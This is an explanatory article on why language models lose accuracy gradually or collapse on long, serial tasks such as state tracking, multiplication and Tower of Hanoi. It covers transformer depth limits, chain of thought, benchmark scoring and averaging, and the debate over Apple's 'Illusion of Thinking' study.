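# Gradual performance loss and outright failure in AI systems, and why benchmarks can miss the gradual kind

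## What gradual loss is and how it differs from collapse

Gradual loss in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a step-by-step decline in accuracy as a task gets larger, longer or more interdependent. Collapse is a fall from high accuracy to near zero over a narrow range of difficulty. For example, a system would show gradual loss if it added up ten invoices correctly nine times in ten, but fifty invoices only six times in ten. It would show collapse if it added up fifty invoices correctly nearly every time, but sixty almost never.

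Engineers tend to prefer gradual loss to collapse. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a principle from car and aircraft testing that a robust system should degrade gracefully instead of failing abruptly. This makes sense when someone can see the decline, as a driver can on a fuel gauge, but AI systems that write text often give no such indication. A wrong answer can have the same layout, tone and confidence as a right one. A *silent error* is a wrong output that gives the user no sign that it is wrong, and *quiet degradation* is gradual loss made up of silent errors.

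### Serial and parallel work in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. To write an answer, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Most leading language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines the numbers that represent a token with those of the tokens before it, then passes the result to the next layer. A layer can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the layers have to run in order because each needs the output of the one below. So a transformer can do a lot of computation at once, but only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next token.

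*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to show why this matters. The player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9. In an easy puzzle, the printed digits alone settle many of the blanks, so ten people could fill ten blanks at once. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so most of the ten would have to wait. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but adding people speeds up only the easy ones.

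A task's *serial depth* is the number of steps that must run one after another because each needs the result of the last. A common source of serial depth is *state tracking*, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a situation that changes with each new input, such as an account balance or the pieces on a chessboard. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each update of such a record in a transformer generally ends up in a higher layer than the last, until the layers run out. A *structural mismatch* between a task and a model occurs when the task needs a kind of computation that the model performs badly or not at all.

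A mismatch need not mean total failure, because Liu and colleagues' argument concerns the worst case. Many instances of a serial problem may have a parallel shortcut, and an approximate answer may be good enough in practice. A model that relied on shortcuts would presumably do well on most short instances but on fewer as they got longer, which would look like a gradual decline.

A model can also get around the limit with *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text that it writes and then reads back before it answers. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a result from the top layers becomes available for another full pass. A model that writes a thousand tokens of intermediate text gets far more serial steps than one that answers at once, but it also has more chances to make a mistake.

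### Four questions behind "quiet or catastrophic"

The distinction people often draw between quiet and catastrophic AI failures combines four separate questions, and the answer to one does not necessarily determine the answers to the others.

Measuring the shape of the accuracy curve as tasks grow takes many attempts at many lengths. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that only length could make it hard. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without chain of thought, even the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

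A smooth curve can consist entirely of abrupt failures. Suppose 1,000 runs each have a 1% chance of a fatal error at every step. About ten fail at the first step, about ten more at the second, and so on. The share of runs still intact declines gradually, even though each run is perfect until the step where it fails outright.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats constant, independent error as a useful baseline that the evidence often contradicts. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered, so an average over all the runs would describe hardly any of them.

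A model can fail without showing the user any sign of error. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard recipe that turns any text into a 32-character fingerprint. The task took 196 dependent calls to small software tools, and the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. Across 105 runs on one hosting provider, the open model gpt-oss-120b produced the correct fingerprint in 21, a wrong one in 13, and none in the other 71, which include some aborted development runs. A missing fingerprint is obvious, but the 13 wrong ones were silent errors because a wrong fingerprint looks as random as a correct one.

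The mix of visible and silent errors can change while accuracy barely moves. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn spoken pizza orders into structured ones, and sorted every output as correct, silently wrong, unreadable to the ordering software, or refused. The larger of their two models got 81.6% of orders right with JSON, a common data format, and 79.7% with a terse symbolic notation. But JSON produced silent errors on 14.9% of orders and the symbolic notation on only 8.3%, because the software could catch more of the symbolic notation's failures. A restaurant might well prefer the less accurate system. These models had under a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so the percentages do not carry over to large models, but the method of counting silent and visible errors separately does.

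*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of silent failures in one working system of AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as write text. The operators had thousands of automated tests. These prevented none of the new kinds of incident, but they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. This is only one system, but it suggests that silent errors delay the tests that would catch them, because people usually write a test after they discover an error.

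Rabanser and colleagues draw similar distinctions for agents. They score consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, whether a system's stated confidence predicts its failures, and how severe the failures are. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability. Their robustness measure covers broken tools and reworded instructions but not longer tasks, so it provides little evidence about the shape of the curve. Their scheme also doesn't cover who responds, because they study systems rather than the people who test them.

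### How the score changes the picture

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. An *exact-match score* counts an answer only if every part is right, while a *partial-credit score* measures the share that is right. On long tasks, the two scores can differ widely for the same outputs.

If each step has the same chance *p* of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, then the chance of getting all *n* steps right is *pⁿ*. Even though per-step accuracy stays at 99%, the chance of getting every step right falls from about 90% for a 10-step task to 61% for 50 steps and 37% for 100.

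Both numbers are accurate. Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of updates that are correct given the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. A run that makes one error, at step 40 of 100, therefore has a step accuracy of 99% but ends with the wrong total. Someone paying invoices needs the exact-match score, while someone skimming a rough translation may be content with partial credit.

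Small differences in per-step accuracy matter a great deal here. Under the same assumptions, Sinha and colleagues derive the length at which a model still succeeds half the time, which is ln 0.5 divided by ln *p*. That gives about 69 steps at 99% and about 690 at 99.9%. The MD5 experiment shows the same sensitivity. Pai and Xian note that 99% per step predicts success on about 14% of 196-step runs. The 21 correct results out of 34 completed runs, or 62%, correspond to about 99.75% per step. A difference of three-quarters of a point, easy to overlook in a table of results, separates a procedure that usually fails from one that usually works. (Counting all 71 unfinished runs as failures would bring the success rate down to 20%.)

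The formula is only a baseline. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) reports results for a model trained to operate software through its screen. Step accuracy stayed roughly flat as tasks got longer, but whole-task accuracy fell from 21.3% on five-step tasks to 7.6% on six-step tasks. Step accuracy at those lengths was between 64% and 71%, so one more step should have lowered whole-task accuracy only to about 14% or 15%. Something else contributed to the drop, possibly clustered errors or a different mix of tasks at six steps.

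The baseline helps distinguish gradual loss from collapse. If the error rate is constant and errors are independent, the task has to become about 22 times longer for exact-match accuracy to drop from 90% to 10%, whatever the value of *p*. At 99% accuracy per step, the task would have to grow from roughly 10 steps to 230. A fall over a much narrower range of lengths needs another explanation. One should check the horizontal axis first, though. If each level of "difficulty" doubles the number of steps, a 22-fold increase spans fewer than five levels, and a slow accumulation of errors will look like a collapse.

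This point about scores comes from a debate about improvement, not decline. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness came mostly from the choice of score. Suppose the task is addition with a five-digit answer, and the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as models grow. The expected number of wrong digits falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Exact-match accuracy, which requires all five digits to be right, rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like an ability appearing suddenly.

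Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and the sudden jumps in performance became gradual changes. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scores, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

Not everyone accepts that this settles the matter. The 2022 paper had already presented three tasks on which the jump remained under partial-credit scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth scores can improve without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), doubts that counting wrong digits is a sensible measure of arithmetic, and lists tasks where jumps remain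 under other scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. None of these objections affects the fairly modest point that carries over to long tasks, which is that a sharp bend in an exact-match curve is not enough to show a sharp change in the model.

### What an average leaves out

Even a well-chosen score can miss a gradual loss if the affected items are a small part of the benchmark. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 items, 50 of which involve long chains of dependent steps. After an update, accuracy on those 50 falls from 90% to 50%, and nothing else changes. The model now gets 25 of them right instead of 45, so its overall score falls only from 90% to 88%.

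The 2-point drop might go unnoticed because scores also vary by chance. The usual measure of that variation, the standard error, is about 1.4 points for the difference between two independent runs of this size, so the drop is about one and a half standard errors. Analysts commonly want about two before they take a difference seriously. On the 50 items alone, the fall is 40 points against a standard error of about 8, or nearly five standard errors. Pooling these items with the rest therefore obscures strong evidence of a loss. If the update had also raised the other 950 items from 90% to 93%, the headline score would have risen to almost 91%.

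The example favours the benchmark in assuming that someone calculates the standard error. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST, the US standards agency, applied a more careful statistical model to results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. With better error bars, a reader could judge how far to trust the 2-point drop but still wouldn't know where it came from.

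To see gradual loss, an evaluator has to break the benchmark score down. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes reporting how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. If a model scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, the average describes neither. Evenness varied widely across the 19 multiple-choice benchmarks studied. Removing near-duplicate items significantly shifted model accuracies on the uneven benchmarks, while scores on the even ones held steady. The method groups items by how similarly a model treats them, so it would not necessarily group together the items that require long chains of dependent steps. An evaluator who suspects that the length of these chains is causing the loss has to label the items for it.

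### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The claim to test has two parts, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that structural mismatch can cause gradual loss. The second is that there are fewer *dedicated evaluations* (tests built to measure one suspected weakness) for gradual loss than for dramatic failures.

The claim about mismatch is modest because it uses the word "can", so a single clean case would establish it. Clean cases are hard to find because length causes other problems too. Sinha and colleagues separated two of these problems by editing the record of earlier turns. When the record had no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the amount of text itself lowers accuracy. When the record contained planted mistakes, accuracy was lower still, so errors led to more errors. Neither effect requires a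 shortage of serial steps. The mismatch explanation would be weaker if items of equal length but little serial depth showed the same decline, or if extra serial steps made no difference.

The evidence so far on extra steps favours the explanation. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four additions in one turn when answering without chain of thought. The related model R1, which writes out its working, completed more than 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 in the same way. But these results are also hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on what transformers can do, since the number of additions rose so much when models could write out their working.

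The claim that evaluations neglect gradual losses would be weakened if a careful count found as many dedicated tests for them as for similarly harmful dramatic failures. The comparison has to account for harm because, if dramatic failures do more damage, it makes sense to test for them more. Strong versions of the claim already face counterexamples. Sinha and colleagues built a dedicated evaluation of gradual loss, as did Pai and Xian, and Chen and colleagues describe a line of work on how long a task an agent can finish. A count also cannot include losses that nobody has noticed, which makes this half of the hypothesis difficult to refute or confirm.

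## Why transformers struggle to track a changing state

A program that tracks a bank balance stores one number and overwrites it after every payment. A transformer can't overwrite a stored value, so it has to compute each new balance at a later token and usually in a higher layer.

### How the record moves up the layers

Mozer and colleagues write state tracking as *sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)*, where the new state depends on the old state and the latest input. Suppose a model reads a list of payments and, in layer 3, computes the balance after the first one. At the second payment it can look back at the first, but each layer can use only what lower layers have produced. The model therefore can't combine the first balance with the second payment until layer 4, or add the third payment until layer 5. A 40-layer model that spends one layer on each update would run out of layers after 38 payments.

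Problems can start long before that, because the lower layers never receive what the higher layers computed. Mozer and colleagues give the example of Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash what Fred should wear on his feet, it gave advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it replied that this was highly likely.

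Earlier work by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, suggests how this happens. The lower layers represented the word "bank" as a mixture of both meanings, and only much later layers clearly represented it as a riverbank. When the model processed the later question, its lower layers still had access only to the mixture, so the common association between banks and cash machines could shape the answer before the correct meaning was available.

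The paper's other example is a guessing game. The model has to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". Gemini 3 in its fast mode answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. In its thinking mode, it chose 42 in its intermediate text, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

These examples are illustrations, not measurements. Mozer and colleagues say that Gemini sometimes got the bank question right, and that newer and more powerful models are much less prone to the error. The guessing game dates from about 2020, and developers may have trained some models to handle it. It is also fairly weak evidence about depth, because it lasted only two or three guesses and the model could reread its earlier answers and, in thinking mode, the number 42 itself. The bank example fits the depth argument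 better because someone looked inside a model and found that the meaning appeared only in late layers.

The obvious remedy is recurrence, which means feeding the output of a deep layer back into a shallow one at the next token. The model could then keep the record in one place indefinitely. But a recurrent model of this kind has to process its training text in order, while a transformer can process a whole passage in parallel, which is much of the reason developers can train such large ones. Running the same layers several times adds depth and still allows parallel training, but it only postpones the point at which the model runs out of layers.

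### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory makes the depth argument more precise. It models parallel computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates in which signals travel one way from input to output. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path a signal can take.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length *n* (as *n*² or *n*³ does, for example, but not 2ⁿ). The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1. Because the depth is fixed, a circuit for a longer input can have more gates working in parallel but can't run more of them in sequence.

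Theorists have proved that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce whatever a fixed transformer computes in one pass, under standard assumptions about how precisely it stores numbers. If a problem is outside TC⁰, no single transformer can solve it in one pass at every input length. There may also be problems inside TC⁰ that transformers can't solve. The proof doesn't rule out success at any particular length, so a large enough model might handle every input its users give it.

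In the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, Liu and colleagues propose that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem *inherently serial* if it lies outside TC, a larger class than TC⁰ that lets circuit depth grow with the input's length, but only very slowly, as a power of the length's logarithm.

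A simple example is Rule 110, a cellular automaton. It starts with a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and produces the next row from a fixed rule. A cell that is 0 copies its right-hand neighbour. A cell that is 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are also 1. The rule is easy to apply by hand, yet mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. If there were a general way to find row 1,000 without working through the rows in between, the same method would speed up every ordinary computation.

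Nobody has proved that such a trick is impossible. Liu and colleagues assume that TC differs from P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this, but if it were false, there would be no division between parallel and serial problems.

Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to exact answers in the worst case. A Rule 110 row that starts with all zeros stays that way, so predicting it takes no simulation. Someone who wants to know roughly how many cells will be 1 may not need the exact row.

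Liu and colleagues also collect practical evidence. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid robot, a network with eight layers beat one with four layers that were 16 times as wide. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens in total. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that the tasks are inherently serial. Liu and colleagues ask for more experiments on how serial real tasks are.

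### How chain of thought lifts the limit, and what it costs

The TC⁰ ceiling applies to a single pass through the layers. A transformer that writes out intermediate text makes one pass per token, and the number of passes can grow with the size of the problem. This is why Liu and colleagues can say that transformers are not serial unless they use chain of thought.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can solve. A polynomial number of gates is enough for every problem in P, so a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve all of these problems too, including predicting Rule 110.

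The experiments used small transformers trained on four tasks. Three of these probably require serial work, including permutation composition, which is like following a set of cups while someone shuffles them. On these three, the transformers needed many layers or failed altogether without chain of thought, but a few layers were enough with it. The fourth task was addition modulo a fixed number, which parallel circuits can do easily. The theory predicts that this task doesn't need the same depth, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version.

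The number of written steps has to grow with the size of the problem. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little computational power, while a number proportional to the length adds considerably more. Tracking twice as many updates may therefore require about twice as much writing. Mozer and colleagues consider this a wasteful way to keep track of ordinary facts. A person reading a novel, for example, doesn't have to keep restating how two characters are related.

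Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, measured the benefit in a small file-management task. An agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job locked or unlocked a random file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The agent had to work that out from the history, which stayed in its prompt throughout.

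When the open model Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, about 2% did. An equally long string of dots did not reproduce the benefit. This fits the depth argument, since dots give the model more tokens to compute with but carry no results back to the first layer. But an accurate table of every file's lock and location did not reproduce the benefit either, so part of it must come from working out what to do with the state, as well as from tracking it.

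Written notes can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then had the background job lock it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases if its notes were still in the prompt, and in only 10 if they had been removed. With fresh reasoning and the notes in place, it still made 21 errors. With fresh reasoning, the violation rate rose from about 2% to 4.6% when episodes were twice as long and had seven lock changes instead of three. Chain of thought made the loss much smaller here but did not eliminate it. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading systems.

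### Why accuracy tends to decline gradually

Models often lose accuracy gradually as the number of updates grows, partly because they can track many kinds of state without processing the updates one at a time. If a model spent one layer on each update, its accuracy would presumably stay high until it ran out of layers and then collapse.

Parity is the standard example. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method is to read from left to right and flip a switch at every 1, which takes as many steps as there are digits. But a model can also combine the digits in pairs. Take the string 10110010:

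- The first layer splits it into 10, 11, 00 and 10, and marks each pair 1 if it has an odd number of 1s. This gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
- The second layer does the same to those results, 10 and 01, which gives 1, 1.
- The third layer combines the last pair, 11, which gives 0. The string has an even number of 1s.

Each layer halves the number of values left to combine, so *n* digits take log₂ *n* layers. Ten layers are enough for 1,024 digits, and 20 for about a million. The method works because a model can combine two updates before computing the state they act on. For example, two flips of a switch cancel out whether it started on or off.

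The same trick works for any record with a small, fixed number of possible states. The model needs only a short table that gives the final state for each starting state, and it can merge two such tables into one. But a table for Rule 110 would need an entry for every possible row, and a row of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Mozer and colleagues also point out that such proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

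Models have other ways to avoid tracking. If Anna paints a door red in a story and later paints it blue, the model only has to find the latest mention of the door's colour. Transformers are very good at this sort of retrieval. Retrieval fails when the text describes a change without giving the result, as in the file-lock task. A model can also follow several people or objects separately, which splits a long list of events into several short ones. And it can learn rules of thumb that give the right answer on common inputs without carrying out the full procedure. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn both such heuristics and slower, more general methods, and they suggest that a model uses the heuristics when it has too little computation available.

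A shortcut that either works or fails on each list can still make accuracy fall gradually as lists get longer. Suppose a model can work out someone's score only if it changes at most twice, and each update in a list affects one of three people at random. The shortcut then works for 96% of lists with three updates, 68% with six, 18% with 12 and about 0.5% with 24. The model's ability stays the same, but it can handle a smaller share of the longer lists.

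Recent models show a similar pattern. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models lists in which three people gained, lost or exchanged points, and asked for one person's final score. The models could write only 16 tokens, too few to show much working. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100. On lists of three to seven updates, accuracy was also lower when the score in question changed more often: 52.4% for one change, 32.2% for two and 18.2% for four or more. Most errors on the longest lists were silent, since 326 of the 360 replies gave a single wrong number in the requested format.

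When Hou and colleagues raised the models' token limit and told them to write out their steps, accuracy on the shorter lists rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. Most of the gain came from the new instructions, but the original token limit had also caused some of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit that limit on all 140 items with ten or more updates, so its score on those items is weak evidence of how well it can track state.

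More basically, the TC⁰ depth limit can't explain this decline. The order of the updates doesn't matter, because the final score is the starting score plus all the gains and minus all the losses. A constant-depth threshold circuit can compute such a sum, so the theory allows the models to do the task in one pass. The models may never have learned the parallel method in training, or small errors may build up as the lists grow.

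Experiments have not yet settled how full-size models handle state changes. According to *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), earlier studies of how many layers or tokens a model needs for a given number of changes used toy models, and researchers had not examined how larger models process these changes internally.

### The flip-flop experiment

A transformer can fail to track a changing state even when it has enough layers to do so. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They trained small transformers on strings built from three instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores its digit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" must return the digit stored most recently. After *write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read*, the answer is 0. The model only has to remember one bit, and two layers are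 enough in principle because it only needs to find the latest "write".

Each training string had 256 instructions, of which about 80% were "ignore" and the rest were split evenly between "write" and "read". The researchers then tested the models on strings that were rare in training. Some had 98% "ignore" instructions, so the latest "write" was often far back, while others had only 10%, so they contained many "writes" close together.

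The transformers could look perfect on new strings of the usual kind, but they made scattered errors on both rare kinds. The error rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random settings, and even within a single run. The researchers also trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design that carries a stored state from one token to the next. With one-twentieth of the training data, it made no errors in any of 100 runs.

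Liu, Ash and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to eliminate these errors. Training them to concentrate their attention on fewer tokens cut the errors by about a factor of ten. Including the rare kinds of string in the training data worked far better than anything else they tried, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. The researchers discuss two likely causes, neither of which involves running out of layers. A transformer's attention can spread too thinly over a long string, or it can focus sharply on the wrong "write".

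Liu, Ash and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on versions of the task in ordinary text. The larger models could do it, but they made rare errors that became more frequent as the sequence grew. These models are now many generations old, so their error rates are not evidence about current systems. The researchers suggested that similar glitches might account for some of the factual errors that language models make, but they did not test this. The more lasting result is that a model can score nearly perfectly on a test set drawn from the same source as its training data and still fail on unusual inputs.

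### A test of seven theories

TC⁰ is one of several theories about what transformers can compute, and their predictions often conflict. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven of these theories on 19 tasks. They trained small transformers from scratch and tested them on inputs longer than those used in training. They also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off.

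No theory accounted for all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. TC⁰, for example, rules out only two of the 19 tasks, both about whether a path connects two points in a network, and every model failed them. Of the 17 tasks it allows, the small transformers learned only eight well enough to pass at the largest size.

Parity was one of the failures, even though TC⁰ circuits can compute it by using majority gates to count, and combining digits in pairs would take only three layers for eight digits. There are only 256 strings of that length, yet after training on 65,536 examples, four-layer transformers got just 50% to 59% of their training examples right, hardly better than guessing. Since they failed on examples they had already seen, the problem was learning rather than generalisation. One likely reason is that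 changing any single digit changes the answer, so a nearly correct solution barely lowers the training loss.

In another task, models had to decide whether a list of connections in a network included a particular one. Small transformers failed to learn this when the researchers graded only their final answers during training. When the researchers put the question first and graded the model's response to every connection, the same kind of transformer learned the task at most sizes. The architecture could do the lookup, but the original training had not taught the models to do it.

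The pretrained models failed on different tasks from the small transformers. They could find a connection in the list, which the small transformers had failed to do. But at 128 items, they failed at two tasks the small transformers had learned: saying whether at least half the digits in a string were 1s, and reporting the symbol at a given position. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that a large model's abilities depend on its data and training as well as its architecture. Limits derived from the architecture alone will therefore not predict many failures, and an experiment on a small transformer may not predict what a large one can do.

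With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size up to 128. The exceptions included binary addition, where it sometimes ran out of tokens before answering. A small transformer can learn to do some of the newly solved tasks, such as the majority question, in a single pass. Chain of thought can therefore help with a task that doesn't need extra serial steps, so an improvement from it doesn't by itself show that the model first failed for lack of them.

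## Whether models collapse or accumulate errors on long exact procedures

A transformer can get past the depth limit of a single pass by writing out its steps, but each written step is another chance to make a mistake. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about what goes wrong when a procedure gets long. Some think models' reasoning breaks down once problems reach a certain level of difficulty. Others think models have the right procedure throughout but make small errors that add up. The answer affects how far anyone should trust a good score on short problems as a guide to performance on longer ones.

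### Multiplication and composed tasks in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks that combine many simple operations. The models had to multiply whole numbers, solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and pick the numbers with the largest sum from a list without taking any two that were next to each other. On all three, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

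Dziri (2023), a summary also titled *Faith and fate*, reports that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Examples with the working written out raised three-digit accuracy to 92%, but performance on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Adding step-by-step solutions to the training data did not change this.

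Dziri and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first was pattern matching, in which a model recognises pieces of a calculation from its training data without learning the general method. In support, they found that correct answers were strongly linked to the model having seen much of the same calculation in training. The second was error propagation, in which an early mistake spoils the later steps that depend on it. They argued mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% exponentially fast as the problem grows.

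Many of the wrong answers were partly right. The last digits of a product depend only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digits depend mostly on the first digits, so a model can learn to guess both ends without doing the multiplication. For example, 347 × 682 is 236,654. A model that relied on such shortcuts might answer 237,954, which has the right length and the right first two and last two digits. This would be a silent error, because someone who checked the answer with a rough estimate would accept it.

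### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The dispute reached the newspapers in June 2025, after *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The Apple researchers used puzzles because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator.

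The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 127 for seven and 255 for eight.

The study mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to about 64,000 tokens. An answer counted only if every move was legal and the puzzle ended in the right position.

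On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero at eight or nine disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and at about 30 blocks in a block-stacking puzzle. But in Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers have to swap sides, the models were already failing with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, and three pairs takes only 11 moves.

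Two further results suggested that the failures were more than an accumulation of small errors. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less intermediate text, even though it had plenty of tokens left. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt included a solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise and might be facing fundamental barriers.

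### The objections and what survived them

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. The clearest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, so the study had marked models as wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles in a revised version. They pointed out that the models had already failed on much smaller puzzles that did have solutions.

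Lawsen's objection about output limits was less successful. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution with roughly 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens. The models failed by nine disks, where a solution takes only about 5,000. Lawsen accepts that the failures came well before the limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

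This probably explains some failures, but not the ones in which a model made an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues typically found the first wrong move in eight-disk solutions around move 40 or 50 out of 255. Cutting an answer short would leave the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't explain an earlier move that puts a large disk on a small one.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were very accurate, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure. This shows that the models knew the method, a standard textbook example, but not that they could carry it out by hand. An agent that can run code may only need to know the method.

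Randomness was another suggested cause of the failures, but it was not the main one. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a long list of moves gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, it failed at eight disks. With randomness on, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This removed the need for a long answer, but the model still failed consistently with around eight disks or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most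 of these runs, the copies made legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once the researchers used only puzzles that had a solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved some with 100 pairs. These were long but easy, because in a boat for four, one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn, which takes 197 crossings but no searching. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and they needed far fewer crossings but had very few valid routes. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across different puzzles.

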